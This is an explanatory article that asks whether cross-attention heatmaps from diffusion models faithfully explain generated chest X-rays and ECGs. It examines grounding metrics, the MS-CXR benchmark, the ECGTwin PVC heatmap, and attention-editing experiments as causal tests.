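# Do cross-attention maps from diffusion models give trustworthy clinical explanations? Evidence from medical images and ECGs

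## What a cross-attention map is, and what an explanation has to do

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image or a signal by removing the noise step by step. Developers train such models on photographs with captions, and in medicine on chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, so that a user can type a description and get a matching image. Some newer models produce electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, in the same way. Many of these models contain cross-attention layers, which carry information from the text into the image. These layers compute a number, called the attention weight, for each pairing of a word with a place in the image. Software can display the weights as a heatmap over the image.

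A heatmap for the word "effusion" that highlights the fluid at the base of a lung looks like an explanation, and some researchers treat it as one. In *Generate to Ground*, Nützel, Dombrowski and Kainz (2025) argue that good phrase grounding, the task of finding the image region that a phrase describes, lets a reader infer which phrases or regions influenced a system's decision. They count this among the properties a medical model needs. Whether the inference holds depends on how the heatmap is computed and on what an explanation has to do.

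### Removing noise step by step

To train a diffusion model, the software adds a little random noise to an image and repeats this until only noise remains. A neural network then learns to reverse the process by estimating the noise in a noisy image, given the image and the step number. To generate a new image, the software starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise the network estimates, and feeds the result back into the network. After dozens of these rounds, called denoising steps, a clean image remains.

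Most text-to-image systems are latent diffusion models, which do this on a compressed version of the image. The best-known open one is Stable Diffusion. Its autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore images, shrinks a picture of 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 64 by 64 positions and later expands the denoised grid back into a picture. The denoising is done by a U-Net, a network that condenses the grid into coarser versions and then rebuilds it at its original size. A text encoder, which is a language model, turns the prompt into a list of vectors for the U-Net. The autoencoder receives no text, so the prompt affects the picture only through the U-Net.

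The encoder works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Dombrowski, Reynaud and colleagues (2023), in *Trade-offs in Fine-tuned Diffusion Models Between Accuracy and Interpretability*, trained Stable Diffusion further on chest X-rays and found that "consolidation" was one token but "cardiomegaly" was split into four. The list of tokens also includes start and end markers, and padding brings it to 77. In Stable Diffusion's encoder, a token's vector depends on the tokens before it, so the end marker's vector can contain information about the whole phrase. So "the heatmap for *effusion*" means the heatmap of the vector at that word's position in the sentence.

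At each step the software usually runs the U-Net twice, once with the text and once without, and amplifies the difference between the two noise estimates, which ties the picture more closely to the prompt. Dombrowski and colleagues amplified it by a factor of 4 over 75 steps. The heatmap comes from the attention weights in the run with the text. The amplification changes the partly cleaned image that the U-Net receives next, so it affects the maps of all later steps but not the map of the current one.

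### Where the text enters

Cross-attention layers sit at several depths of the U-Net, and each performs the same calculation:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q (the queries) holds one vector for each position in the image grid, and K (the keys) and V (the values) each hold one vector per token. The network computes all three with parameters it learned in training. *Zero-Shot Medical Phrase Grounding with Off-the-shelf Diffusion Models* (Vilouras, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a query as the visual content at a position, a key as a general description of a token, and a value as the fuller detail about that token. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ gives a table of scores, with a row for each position and a column for each token. A high score means that the query and the key match. Dividing the scores by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key vector, keeps longer vectors from inflating them.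 The softmax then turns each row into positive weights that add up to one. Each position receives a weighted average of the value vectors, using the weights in its row.

The cross-attention map of a token is one column of the table of weights, laid out in the shape of the image.

The softmax preserves the differences between the token scores at a position but discards their overall level. Suppose the prompt consists of two tokens, "effusion" and "left", which score 2 and 1 at position A. The softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each by their sum, 10.11. The weights are 0.73 and 0.27. At position B the scores are −1 and −2. The powers are 0.37 and 0.14, their sum is 0.50, and the weights are again 0.73 and 0.27.

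The heatmap for "effusion" has the same colour at A and B because the softmax depends only on the difference between the two tokens' scores, which is 1 in both places. Yet both tokens match the image content well at A, and neither does at B. A cross-attention map shows which token matches best at a position, but not how strong the evidence for that token is.

The same logic applies with 77 tokens. The weights at each position must sum to one, even where the image contains nothing the text describes, and a token's weight can fall at a position just because another token's score rose there. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a tool that tracks this spatial competition between pairs of tokens from step to step.

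The weights also leave out V, the last factor in the formula. Suppose the value vector for "effusion" has length 0.1 and the one for "left" has length 1. Their contributions at position A are then 0.073 and 0.27, so "effusion" has the brighter colour but adds less to the image. The dispute over how far attention weights count as explanations is older, and began with models that classify text.

### One heatmap from thousands of weights

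Vilouras and colleagues ran a model with 11 cross-attention layers for 300 steps, which gives 3,300 maps per token for a single image. Each layer also has several attention heads, which are parallel copies of the calculation with different learned weights. Producing one picture requires combining these maps.

*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual method for combining Stable Diffusion's cross-attention maps, called diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM). The method takes one word's maps from every head, layer and step, enlarges each to the size of the image, and adds them up. Dividing the total by the number of maps gives an average that shows the same pattern. To get a sharp outline, the method keeps the positions whose total reaches a set fraction, such as 0.4, of the map's highest value.

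They tested the result in two ways. First, they generated 200 images, outlined by hand the objects named in each prompt, and measured how much the maps overlapped those outlines, counting only objects from 80 common classes. At the 0.4 threshold, the overlap score (mean intersection over union) was 64.8 out of 100 for realistic prompts and 60.8 for prompts with swapped nouns. A mask covering the whole image scored about 20. Then they had three crowdworkers rate each of 2,800 pairs of a word and a generated image on how well the highlighted area reflected the word. Ratings for nouns, verbs and adjectives were close to "good". In their conclusion, they say they proved the method correct. The two tests show that the maps lie on the named objects and that people find them sensible, but they don't test whether the weights shaped the pixels.

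Other parts of the same paper come closer to that. Given a prompt with two similar nouns, such as a giraffe and a zebra, Stable Diffusion often drew only one of them. Both objects appeared in 72 to 78% of images where the two words' maps overlapped little, but in 10 to 36% where they overlapped heavily. In a prompt about a rusty shovel in a clean shed, the map for "rusty" spread far beyond the shovel. When Tang and colleagues held the layout fixed and changed the adjective to "metallic" and then to "wooden", the shed turned grey and then wooden along with the shovel, which confirmed that the adjective affected the background, as the map had indicated. This test covered only a handful of prompts, but it is a different kind of evidence from overlap because it changed a word and observed the effect on the image.

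The recipe leaves open which layers, steps and heads to include, and these choices change the map. Tang and colleagues found that every layer and step improved the overlap, so they used them all. Vilouras and colleagues, working with chest X-rays, got better results from the middle layers and middle steps. They reasoned that the grid is mostly noise at one end of the process and has too much fine detail at the other. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, varied the heads. They generated 100 animal pictures with Stable Diffusion and averaged either the 30 heads most related to animals or the 30 least related, out of 128. At the 0.4 threshold, the overlap score was 0.78 for the most related heads and 0.62 for the least related, with the same model, images and word. They also gave the model a prompt about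 a mouse and other office objects, and it drew both the animal and the computer device. The average over all heads highlighted both, which hid the fact that the animal-related heads highlighted only the animal and the electronics-related heads only the device.

Each token has its own map, so explaining a phrase also requires choosing which maps to use. Nützel and colleagues show the maps for a report sentence about a consolidation in the right lower lung. The map for "right" covers the right side, the map for "lower" the lower part, and the map for "consolidation" roughly the diseased area, while the map for "the" has no clear pattern. Nützel and colleagues average the maps for the words that carry meaning. Dombrowski and colleagues use the map for the disease name if the phrase contains it, and otherwise the maps for all the words.

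The last step is colouring, which can make weak maps look strong. Tang and colleagues rescale the colours for each map separately, so a map whose values run from 0.010 to 0.012 gets the same deep red at its peak as one that runs from 0.1 to 0.9. They point out that the weights behind their map for a comma are weak. Vilouras and colleagues rescale before averaging, so a nearly flat map from one layer counts as much as a sharply peaked map from another. Their selected layers work on a 16 by 16 grid, so each weight covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the X-ray. The smooth contours of the final heatmap come from interpolation, which makes it look more detailed than the weights are.

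This procedure also works on real images. To get a map for a real X-ray, the software adds noise to the X-ray, runs the U-Net on the noisy image and a phrase from the report, and stores the attention weights. Most of the medical tests work this way because radiologists have already marked the disease on real images.

### Four things one can ask of a map

The word "explanation" covers four properties that are easy to confuse. Localisation is how well a map overlaps the region an expert has marked. Plausibility is how convincing the map looks to a clinician. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what produced the model's output. Clinical usefulness is whether showing the map improves clinicians' decisions.

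*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, separates plausibility from faithfulness and notes that an explanation can have either without the other. Its example is pneumothorax, air that has escaped into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a drain, and some diagnostic models learned to recognise the drain instead of the air. If a heatmap from such a model highlights the drain, it is faithful, because the drain drove the prediction. It is also implausible, because no radiologist would diagnose a pneumothorax from a drain, and it may well miss the marked region too. A heatmap that highlighted the escaped air would look right but would not show what the model used. The review considers this second case more worrying, because a reader cannot tell such a map from a faithful one by inspecting it.

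A map can also localise well without being faithful to the model's computation. The heart sits in much the same place in every chest X-ray, so a map that always lit up the lower middle of the picture would overlap the radiologist's box for an enlarged heart quite well, whatever the model had computed. Nützel and colleagues found something similar in their own model, where the map of the start marker, which doesn't represent a word, located disease remarkably well. They attribute this to the model's image bias, a tendency that comes from the picture rather than the phrase. But their text encoder is CXR-BERT, which Boecking, Usuyama and colleagues (2022) trained in *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing* so that the vector of its opening marker summarises a whole section of a report. The marker's map may well reflect the phrase after all, and its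 overlap with the disease can't show which explanation is right.

Plausibility, unlike the others, depends on the viewer. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the explanation a method produces from the clinician's interpretation of it, which varies with training and context. Clinical usefulness also involves people, but only a comparison of decisions made with and without the map can show whether the map is useful. For example, a map that marks a tumour exactly adds nothing for a radiologist who had already seen the tumour.

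A diagnostic classifier takes an image and returns a diagnosis, so a faithful heatmap shows the grounds for the diagnosis. A text-to-image model takes a diagnosis and returns an image, so a perfectly faithful map would show which word shaped which part of the synthetic image. It could not show the grounds for a diagnosis, because the user supplied the diagnosis in the prompt.

### Reading chest X-rays and ECGs

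In a chest X-ray, air looks dark, and fluid, soft tissue and bone look lighter. Healthy lungs therefore appear as two dark areas with the paler heart between them, and most lung diseases show up as pale patches within those areas. The patient is shown facing the viewer, so the right lung appears on the left of the image. Reports describe locations with terms such as "apical" (at the top of the lung), "basilar" (at the bottom) and "bilateral" (on both sides).

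MS-CXR is the standard test set for phrase grounding in these images. Boecking and colleagues released it with their 2022 paper, and PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data, distributes it to credentialed users. It contains 1,153 pairs of a phrase and its marked region, across 1,047 images and eight findings.

| Finding | What it is | Usual look | Pairs in MS-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | Collapse of part of a lung | Pale patch or band | 61 |
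| Cardiomegaly | Enlarged heart | Wide heart shadow | 333 |
| Consolidation | Air spaces filled with fluid or pus | Dense pale area | 117 |
| Oedema | Excess fluid in the lung tissue | Diffuse haze, often on both sides | 46 |
| Lung opacity | General term for any abnormally pale area | Pale area | 81 |
| Pleural effusion | Fluid between lung and chest wall | Pale zone, usually at the base | 96 |
| Pneumonia | Infection of the lung | Pale patch | 182 |
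| Pneumothorax | Air between lung and chest wall | Dark zone, often a thin rim | 237 |

Pneumothorax is the exception. Every method Vilouras and colleagues compared, including their own, did badly on it. They suggest that a dark zone may be harder to tell from normal lung than a bright one.

The phrases come from real reports and dictations, and two board-certified radiologists checked that each one matched its box. They rejected 222 of 817 candidates, removing phrases that expressed strong doubt or described unrelated problems in different places, and boxes that were wrong or too large. The set is therefore cleaner than ordinary hospital text, but it has two limits that affect the scores. The findings are very unequal in number, yet published averages usually give each finding the same weight, so 46 cases of oedema count for as much as 333 enlarged hearts. Boecking and colleagues also did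 not sample healthy patients, so MS-CXR can show whether a map lands on a disease that is present but offers almost no test of whether the map stays weak when the disease is absent. That test would be useful because the softmax distributes its full weight at every position in the image.

An ECG is a line that rises and falls over time, with the same pattern in each heartbeat. A small bump, the P wave, appears when the upper chambers, the atria, activate electrically. The tall, narrow QRS complex follows as the main pumping chambers, the ventricles, activate. The nearly flat ST segment comes next, and then the rounded T wave as the ventricles recover. The standard recording has twelve leads, which show the same activity from different angles. Six come from electrodes on the limbs (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) and six from electrodes across the chest (V1 to V6).

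The location of the evidence on an ECG depends on the diagnosis. In one common type of heart attack, the ST segment rises only in the leads that face the damaged area, such as II, III and aVF for the underside of the heart. A useful heatmap has to highlight both that segment and those leads. In atrial fibrillation, a disordered rhythm of the atria, the P waves are missing and the beats come at irregular intervals across the whole strip, and it is far from clear what a correct heatmap should highlight. In ECGTwin, a model that generates ECGs from text, each text token is a whole report statement, so one heatmap represents a complete finding.

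### Scoring a map against an expert's box

Four measures recur in the research on chest X-rays, all of them measures of localisation.

Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how much the heatmap overlaps the box. A threshold turns the heatmap into a mask, and the score is the area the mask and box share divided by the total area they cover. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. Boecking and colleagues average the score over five thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, and Vilouras and colleagues do the same. Nützel and colleagues instead fit a statistical model to each heatmap to get a single mask. A low threshold such as 0.1 tends to produce an overly large mask, which lowers the average, so scores from the two procedures are not comparable, although both are called mIoU.

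The pixel AUC-ROC is the chance that a random pixel inside the box has a higher value than a random pixel outside it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect map would score 1. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images in which the highest-valued pixel falls inside the box. Dombrowski and colleagues chose this measure to imitate a reader whose eye goes first to the brightest spot, and they warn that one stray value in a corner can spoil the result.

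The contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) needs no threshold. It subtracts the mean value outside the box from the mean inside, then divides by the square root of the sum of the two variances. With means of 0.6 inside and 0.3 outside, and variances of 0.04 and 0.05, the CNR is 0.3/√0.09 = 1.0.

Swapping the means, so that the map is brighter outside the box than inside it, changes the CNR to −1.0, as it should for a map that highlights the wrong area. Boecking and colleagues, however, defined the measure with the absolute value of the difference, so the wrong map also scores 1.0. Averaging makes the problem worse, because one image at 1.0 and another at −1.0 average to zero in the signed form but to 1.0 in the absolute form.

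This happens with real models. Dombrowski and colleagues trained a model's text encoder along with its image network and, in a single training run, measured an absolute CNR of 0.386 and a signed CNR of 0.075. When the text encoder was left unchanged, the maps were mostly in the right place and the two figures were 0.944 and 0.942. For pneumothorax, Vilouras and colleagues report an absolute CNR of 0.46 and a signed CNR of −0.08. A published CNR is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is absolute or signed, and the absolute form overstates the quality of bad maps most.

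Multiplying every value in a map by 100 changes neither CNR nor AUC-ROC, so a map of tiny, almost uniform weights can score as well as a strong one. Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same maps. In tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, Stable Diffusion reached an AUC-ROC of 80% for oedema before any training on X-rays, yet the brightest pixel in its maps fell inside the box in only 15% of cases. They suggest that some diseases tend to occur in regions, such as the lungs, that the model weights highly anyway.

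## A synthetic ECG and its heatmap: the ECGTwin case

ECGTwin is a diffusion model that generates the ECG a particular patient might have with a heart condition the user chooses. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised February 2026) present one heatmap of cross-attention weights as evidence that the model is explainable. They conclude that it offers the interpretability doctors need before they can adopt such a system.

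The user gives ECGTwin a real ECG from the patient and a target condition, which consists of short report statements such as "Atrial fibrillation" plus an age, a sex and a heart rate. The model generates a ten-second, twelve-lead recording that Lai and colleagues call a digital twin, intended mainly as training data for diagnostic software tuned to one person. They trained ECGTwin on MIMIC-IV-ECG, a public collection of about 800,000 recordings from some 160,000 patients, each with 1 to 17 report statements. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiffuSETS*, which presents an earlier model trained on the same data, that a machine wrote those statements. ECGTwin therefore learned what "PVC" looks like from a computer's readings, which a cardiologist might sometimes dispute.

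### Two routes into the generator

In the first of ECGTwin's two stages, a network condenses the patient's real ECG into a "base vector" of 256 numbers, which should describe the person and leave out the current illness. Nobody knows the correct vector for a patient, so Lai and colleagues trained the network on pairs of ECGs to produce similar vectors when both came from the same person and dissimilar vectors when they came from different people.

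The second stage is a latent diffusion model. An autoencoder compresses the recording from 1,024 time points in 12 leads to 128 positions with four numbers each, and another network removes noise from this compressed version over 1,000 steps. At each step, the network also receives the target condition, the base vector and the step number.

ECGTwin takes in the report statements through cross-attention. A text encoder turns each statement into one vector. The software appends the age, sex and heart rate to it, projects the result to the right size and adds a code for the statement's place in the list. The resulting vectors supply the keys and values. Each position in the ECG then has one weight per statement, so readers don't have to choose between maps for single words such as "right", "lower" and "consolidation", as they do in the chest X-ray work.

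ECGTwin combines age, sex and heart rate with the statements, but these three inputs can't appear directly on the map. In the formula that Lai and colleagues give, they add the same vector to the key of every statement. This shifts every statement's score at a given position by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift because it depends only on the differences between scores. The three inputs still affect the ECG through the value vectors, where they make the same contribution at every position. Heart rate sets the spacing of the beats, so the map omits one of the main influences on where a beat falls.

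The base vector and the step number enter by adaptive normalisation. A small network turns their sum into numbers that rescale and shift the signal's features in the same way at every position, so there are no weights to plot as a heatmap. The base vector still has a large effect. In a test on three patients, Lai and colleagues used the vectors from the first network to measure how much more alike one patient's ECGs were than those of different patients. The score was 0.333 for ECGTwin and 0.169 when they set the base vector to zero. If a generated QRS complex is unusually wide because the patient's own complexes are wide, no heatmap will show that.

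### The PVC heatmap

A premature ventricular complex (PVC) is an extra beat that starts early, in the ventricles instead of the atria. It usually has no P wave before it, and its QRS complex is wide and misshapen because the impulse takes a slower path through the muscle.

Lai and colleagues used ECGTwin to generate an ECG with PVC from one woman's normal ECG. For this demonstration they used a version of the model that has no autoencoder and denoises the ECG signal directly. They then averaged the cross-attention weights of the PVC statement at step 100 and drew them as a heatmap over lead V1. The malformed QRS complexes appear where the weight is highest. They argue that this alignment shows the model is "capable of correctly identifying and localizing clinically meaningful patterns".

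There are good reasons to take this seriously. The woman's own ECG was normal, so the abnormal beats must come from the target condition, and in ECGTwin the report statements enter the generator only through cross-attention. Without the autoencoder, each place on the map corresponds to a moment in the recording, because there is no decoder that could shift features. A PVC also has a definite position and a well-known appearance, so a reader can check whether the map is right. A map is unlikely to mark that position by chance. A QRS complex of 0.12 seconds, the usual minimum for a PVC, covers only about 12 of the 1,024 time points. Even a map that always highlighted one randomly chosen QRS complex would find a single abnormal beat only about once in 12 tries at an ordinary heart rate.

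The weight is lower on the normal beats, which serve as a partial control. The heatmap is therefore reasonable evidence that the PVC statement's weights are related to the PVC beats in this recording.

The map is much weaker evidence that the model localises clinical patterns in general. Lai and colleagues show the map of one statement for one patient at one step. They give no overlap score, no map of a different statement for comparison and no clinician's rating of the map, in the main text or in the appendices. The appendices contain further cases, with the inputs and the generated recordings. In one, ECGTwin generates a recording with atrial fibrillation for a woman in her seventies whose rhythm was slow but regular. In another, a 65-year-old man's heart rate goes from 91 to 158 beats per minute with a probable supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles.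 These cases show what ECGTwin can generate, but they include no measurement of a heatmap. They would also be harder tests than the PVC, because atrial fibrillation and tachycardia affect the whole strip.

### Where the weight comes from

The weights at each moment add up to one across the report statements. If the user enters only "PVC" and the software adds no padding tokens that also receive weight, the softmax has only one score and the weight is 1 at every moment. The heatmap would be a single solid colour even if the generated PVC were perfect.

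With two statements, the weights at each point add up to 1, so one map is high where the other is low. Suppose the request reads "Sinus rhythm" (the normal rhythm) and "PVC", and the score for "PVC" is 1 throughout the recording. If the score for "Sinus rhythm" is 3 at the ordinary beats and 0 at the abnormal one, the weight for "PVC" is 0.12 at the ordinary beats and 0.73 at the abnormal one. The map for "PVC" would light up in the right place even though the score for "PVC" never changed. The maps of the other statements and the scores before the softmax would show whether something like this happened in the published case.

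The choice of step also matters. Denoising counts down from step 1,000, so 90% of the steps are done by step 100. Under the noise schedule that Lai and colleagues describe, the signal at step 100 is the clean ECG multiplied by 0.93, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.36. At step 500, the multiplier is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.92. If the special version kept this schedule, a tall, wide beat would already stand out at step 100.

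The network computes its queries from that working signal. A high weight at the abnormal beat may therefore mean that the network matches the statement to a beat that formed hundreds of steps earlier, rather than that the statement put the beat there. Maps from the early steps, when the recording is still mostly noise, would show more directly whether the statement influenced the beat's formation. Tang and colleagues, whose method for Stable Diffusion is the usual one, sum the maps from all the steps, which at least includes those in which the layout forms.

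The heatmap comes from a special version of ECGTwin without an autoencoder, but the quality scores that Lai and colleagues report are for the version with one. Results from the earlier model, *DiffuSETS*, suggest that this difference matters. Removing its autoencoder raised the average heart rate error from 4.15 to 7.04 beats per minute and the statistical distance between generated and real ECGs from 23.6 to 48.9. It also raised the agreement between the ECG and the requested text from 0.812 to 0.840. A network without the autoencoder may therefore follow the text more closely than the standard one, so a tidy heatmap from the special version does not guarantee an equally tidy one from the version people would use.

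### One weight for twelve leads

The evidence for a heart attack lies in particular leads, but ECGTwin's heatmap probably can't distinguish between them. In the standard version, the autoencoder blends the twelve leads into four channels, and each statement has one weight for each of the 128 positions, which cover about 78 milliseconds apiece. Lai and colleagues don't describe how the special version arranges its input. If it also treats the leads as channels, which is the natural reading of a signal stored as 1,024 time points by 12 leads, all twelve share one weight per statement at each moment. The heatmap would then have the same colours over lead V1 as over lead II.

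Having only one weight per moment isn't a problem in the paper's example, because a PVC is one beat that all twelve leads record at the same moment. But the target conditions in the appendix include "Possible anterior infarct", damage to the front of the heart that shows mainly in some of the chest leads, and septal T wave changes, which concern the leads near V1 and V2. They also include "Poor R wave progression", in which the upward spike of the QRS complex fails to grow from one chest lead to the next as it normally does. Recognizing this requires comparing leads. A map with one weight per moment could highlight the QRS complexes, but it couldn't show a reader which leads to compare.

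First-degree atrioventricular block, another target in the appendix, poses a different problem because its sign is an abnormally long gap between the start of the P wave and the QRS complex. The impulse takes longer to reach the ventricles, but each wave looks normal on its own. A map might reasonably highlight the P wave, the QRS complex or the flat stretch between them, so an evaluator would have to decide which counts as correct before scoring it.

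### Following the text without a heatmap

Lai and colleagues also built cut-down versions of ECGTwin to find out what each route contributes. One keeps cross-attention for the reports and adds the base vector and the step to the signal's features. Another replaces cross-attention for the reports by joining all the statements into one text, encoding it as a single vector and feeding that in by adaptive normalisation along with everything else. They built each version on both a transformer and a U-Net.

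ECGTwin measures how well generated ECGs match the requested reports by encoding both as vectors in a shared space and calculating their cosine similarity. A score of 1 means the ECG and report vectors point in the same direction. The paper also measures the distance between the distributions of generated and real ECGs (the Fréchet inception distance, or FID), where lower is better.

| Version | Text agreement, transformer | Text agreement, U-Net | FID, transformer | FID, U-Net |
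|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ECGTwin | 0.789 | 0.784 | 26 | 18 |
| Cross-attention for the reports, base vector and step simply added | 0.783 | 0.780 | 99 | 175 |
| Adaptive normalisation for everything | 0.752 | 0.763 | 51 | 34 |

The version with no cross-attention for the reports produces no cross-attention map for them, yet it follows the text nearly as well on this measure, scoring 0.752 against 0.789 for the full model. The gap is hard to interpret because Lai and colleagues give no score for real ECGs paired with their own reports or with the wrong ones. The two competing models they tested scored 0.674 and 0.709. The version without cross-attention also receives all the statements merged into a single vector, so part of its lower score may come from the merging.

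On PTB-XL, a separate ECG dataset that none of the versions had trained on, the transformer's corresponding scores were 0.708 and 0.729. The ordering is the same and the gap is smaller.

This weakens the inference that, because the model draws what the text describes, its attention weights show where the text acts. The PVC heatmap could still be right, since everything the statements contribute in the full model passes through cross-attention. But in the version without cross-attention, the text has the same influence on every position, so the rest of the network must determine where an abnormal beat goes. The full model could place the beat in much the same way, with its attention weights following the beat once it exists. Testing this requires changing the weights and seeing whether the beat moves. Lai and colleagues take a step in that direction with an editing experiment that reuses attention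 maps from one generation in another.

### A generated beat is not a diagnosis

ECGTwin generated a PVC because the user asked for one, so the phrase "correctly identifying" wrongly suggests that the model found something in a patient's ECG. Even a faithful heatmap would explain only how the model generated that synthetic beat, and would not tell a doctor whether a real patient has PVCs.

ECGTwin was linked to diagnosis in a simulated application. Lai and colleagues trained a classifier to separate normal from abnormal ECGs, then adjusted it separately for each of 293 patients, using ECGs that ECGTwin had generated from the patient's earliest recording. Average accuracy per patient rose from 75.5% to 81.6%. However, the classifier is a different network with no cross-attention to the reports, so a heatmap from ECGTwin would show how a training example was generated but not why the classifier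 called a particular ECG abnormal.

Researchers could try using the generator on real recordings, as they do with chest X-rays, and check the map for "PVC" against beats that a cardiologist has marked. Lai and colleagues report no such test and mention real ECGs only as a possible extension of their editing method.

### Other text-to-ECG models

Heatmaps like ECGTwin's are unusual among models of this kind. DiffuSETS also has cross-attention layers, but it joins all the report statements into one prompt, which a text encoder turns into one vector. The software attaches heart rate, age and sex to that vector and passes the result to cross-attention as a single key. The softmax therefore gives that key a weight of 1 everywhere, and there are no separate statements to compare.

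In DiffuSETS, cardiologists compared 100 generated ECGs with their reports and found that 76% matched every statement. This evaluated the generated ECGs, and ECGTwin's heatmap lacks a similar expert assessment.

LAVQ-Editor, the competing model that scored 0.674 in the ECGTwin comparison, is also described as locating disease features, though it isn't a diffusion model. *Personalized Heart Disease Detection via ECG Digital Twin Generation* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) says it uses a text description of the disease to localise these features and separate them from the patient's normal ones. It does this as part of editing an ECG.

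*Simulator and Experience Enhanced Diffusion Model for Comprehensive ECG Generation* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents SE-Diff, a more recent diffusion model trained with help from a simulator, a set of equations that generates the P, QRS and T waves of a heartbeat. A section described as a mechanistic analysis contains graphs of the noise schedule, four simulated heartbeats and a comparison of one generated ECG with its real counterpart, but no attention maps.

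SE-Diff's cross-attention could in principle supply heatmaps, since one part of the paper describes a separate vector for each token of the report and one more for the patient's age, sex and similar data. These maps would be less complete than ECGTwin's because SE-Diff also uses the average of the text vectors to rescale the features of the whole signal, and the maps would not show that influence. Much of the text also comes from outside the original report. SE-Diff looks up patients with similar diagnoses, medicines and procedures, and a language model combines their ECG findings with the patient's own into a paragraph of 60 to 120 words. The heatmap for a word in that paragraph could therefore reflect a finding that is absent from the patient's own report.

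## Testing a map by changing it: attention editing in diffusion models

A heatmap next to a finished ECG shows only that high weights and an abnormal beat coincide. Testing whether the weights affect the beat requires changing them and generating the recording again. Image researchers have run this kind of test since 2022, and their results are the best argument that cross-attention maps show weights that affect the output.

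### Prompt-to-prompt editing

Hertz, Mokady and colleagues introduced the technique in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022). They wanted to change one word of a prompt and keep the rest of the picture. If a model has drawn a lemon cake and the user asks for a pumpkin cake from the same starting noise, the new cake usually has a quite different shape and position. Prompt-to-prompt editing avoids this as follows:

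1. The software generates the lemon cake and saves the cross-attention weights from every layer, head and denoising step.
2. It starts a second generation from the same noise, with "pumpkin" in place of "lemon".
3. At each step it discards the weights that the network computes for the new prompt and inserts the saved ones. The column for "lemon" now serves "pumpkin".
4. The network still computes the value vectors from the new prompt, so each layer outputs the old weights multiplied by the new values.

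Each position therefore takes the same share from each token as before, but the token that stood for lemon now stands for pumpkin. The model produces a pumpkin cake with the layout of the lemon cake. Comparing this run with one that uses the same noise but no inserted weights is a causal test, because the two runs differ only in the weights.

The inserted weights can override the text. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" and inserted the saved weights at every step, the model drew a bicycle. Stopping the insertion partway let the car take its own shape. In another example, they inserted only the weights for "butterfly" and changed the rest of the prompt, which kept the butterfly and replaced its surroundings. Of their examples, this one comes closest to testing a single token's map.

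Prompt-to-prompt editing inserts a separate attention map for each head, layer and step. Averaging these maps into one heatmap loses information that affects the picture. Suppose a token has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in two layers, and its value vector has length 10 in the first layer and 1 in the second. Its contributions add up to 9.1. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5 they add up to 5.5, yet the averaged heatmap shows 0.5 in both cases. Prompt-to-prompt editing therefore shows that the full set of weights influences where things appear, but not that one averaged heatmap accounts for their placement.

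### The same edit on an ECG

Lai and colleagues adapted the method to ECGTwin so that a user can add a report statement to a recording the model has already generated. From step 1,000 down to a chosen switching step, τ, the second run uses only the saved weights. After that, it appends the new statement's weights to the saved ones.

Their example starts from a synthetic ECG with the statements "sinus rhythm", "Low QRS voltages in precordial leads" and "abnormal ecg", to which they add "Right bundle branch block". This block delays the impulse to the right ventricle, which widens the QRS complex and changes its shape. They report that the edited recording has clear signs of the block in all twelve leads and keeps its timing and shape elsewhere.

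The new statement clearly changed the output, but the role of the saved weights is less clear than in the cake example. ECGTwin encodes each statement separately, so adding one at the end of the list leaves the vectors of the others unchanged. Until step τ, the second run therefore has the same noise, weights and values as the first and produces the same unfinished recording. The beats may keep their timing because they had already formed by step τ, rather than because of the saved weights. Testing this would require adding the statement at step τ without inserting any saved weights, but Lai and colleagues report no such comparison and give no value for τ.

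The appended weights also break the rule that the weights at each position add up to one. If the new statement has a weight of 0.3 somewhere, the total there becomes 1.3, and the published procedure does not rescale the weights. In an ordinary generation, adding the statement would reduce the others' weights, but here its contribution is added to theirs.

Right bundle branch block is also a poor test of placement because it usually alters every beat. A premature beat would be more informative because an edit could put it in the wrong place.

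### Layout without cross-attention

Cross-attention, convolutions and self-attention all affect layout. Convolutions mix each position with its neighbours, and self-attention lets every position take information from every other. Text information that enters at one position can therefore move to another in the next layer. A cross-attention map shows where the information entered, which may not be where it had its effect.

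Tumanyan, Geyer and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Features for Text-Driven Image-to-Image Translation*, preserved the layout of an image without inserting any cross-attention weights. They copied features from one intermediate layer of Stable Diffusion, along with self-attention maps, from a guidance image into a new generation. The new image kept the original's pose and outline while the new prompt changed the subject or style. Copying the features alone didn't preserve the structure well enough, and copying only the self-attention maps left it misaligned. They argue that cross-attention captures rough, object-level regions, and that finer structure, such as object parts, comes from the spatial features and self-attention.

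Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, tested both kinds of attention in Stable Diffusion 1.5. When they replaced the cross-attention maps in all layers, a dog changed only partly into a rabbit and a black car did not turn coral. The edits worked without this replacement. Replacing the self-attention maps in layers 4 to 14 instead preserved the structure and still allowed the edit. This method followed the requested change better than prompt-to-prompt editing on all four of their datasets, although the margin was small on some.

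To explain the failures, the researchers trained small classifiers to identify the animal or colour in a prompt from a single word's attention map. Random guessing among the ten options would be right about 10% of the time. From cross-attention maps, the classifiers recognised "sheep" 98% of the time and "orange" 93%. From self-attention maps, the figures were 44% and 0%. From the cross-attention map for "car", the classifiers could sometimes identify the colour in the prompt, with 80% accuracy for orange but only 16% for yellow.

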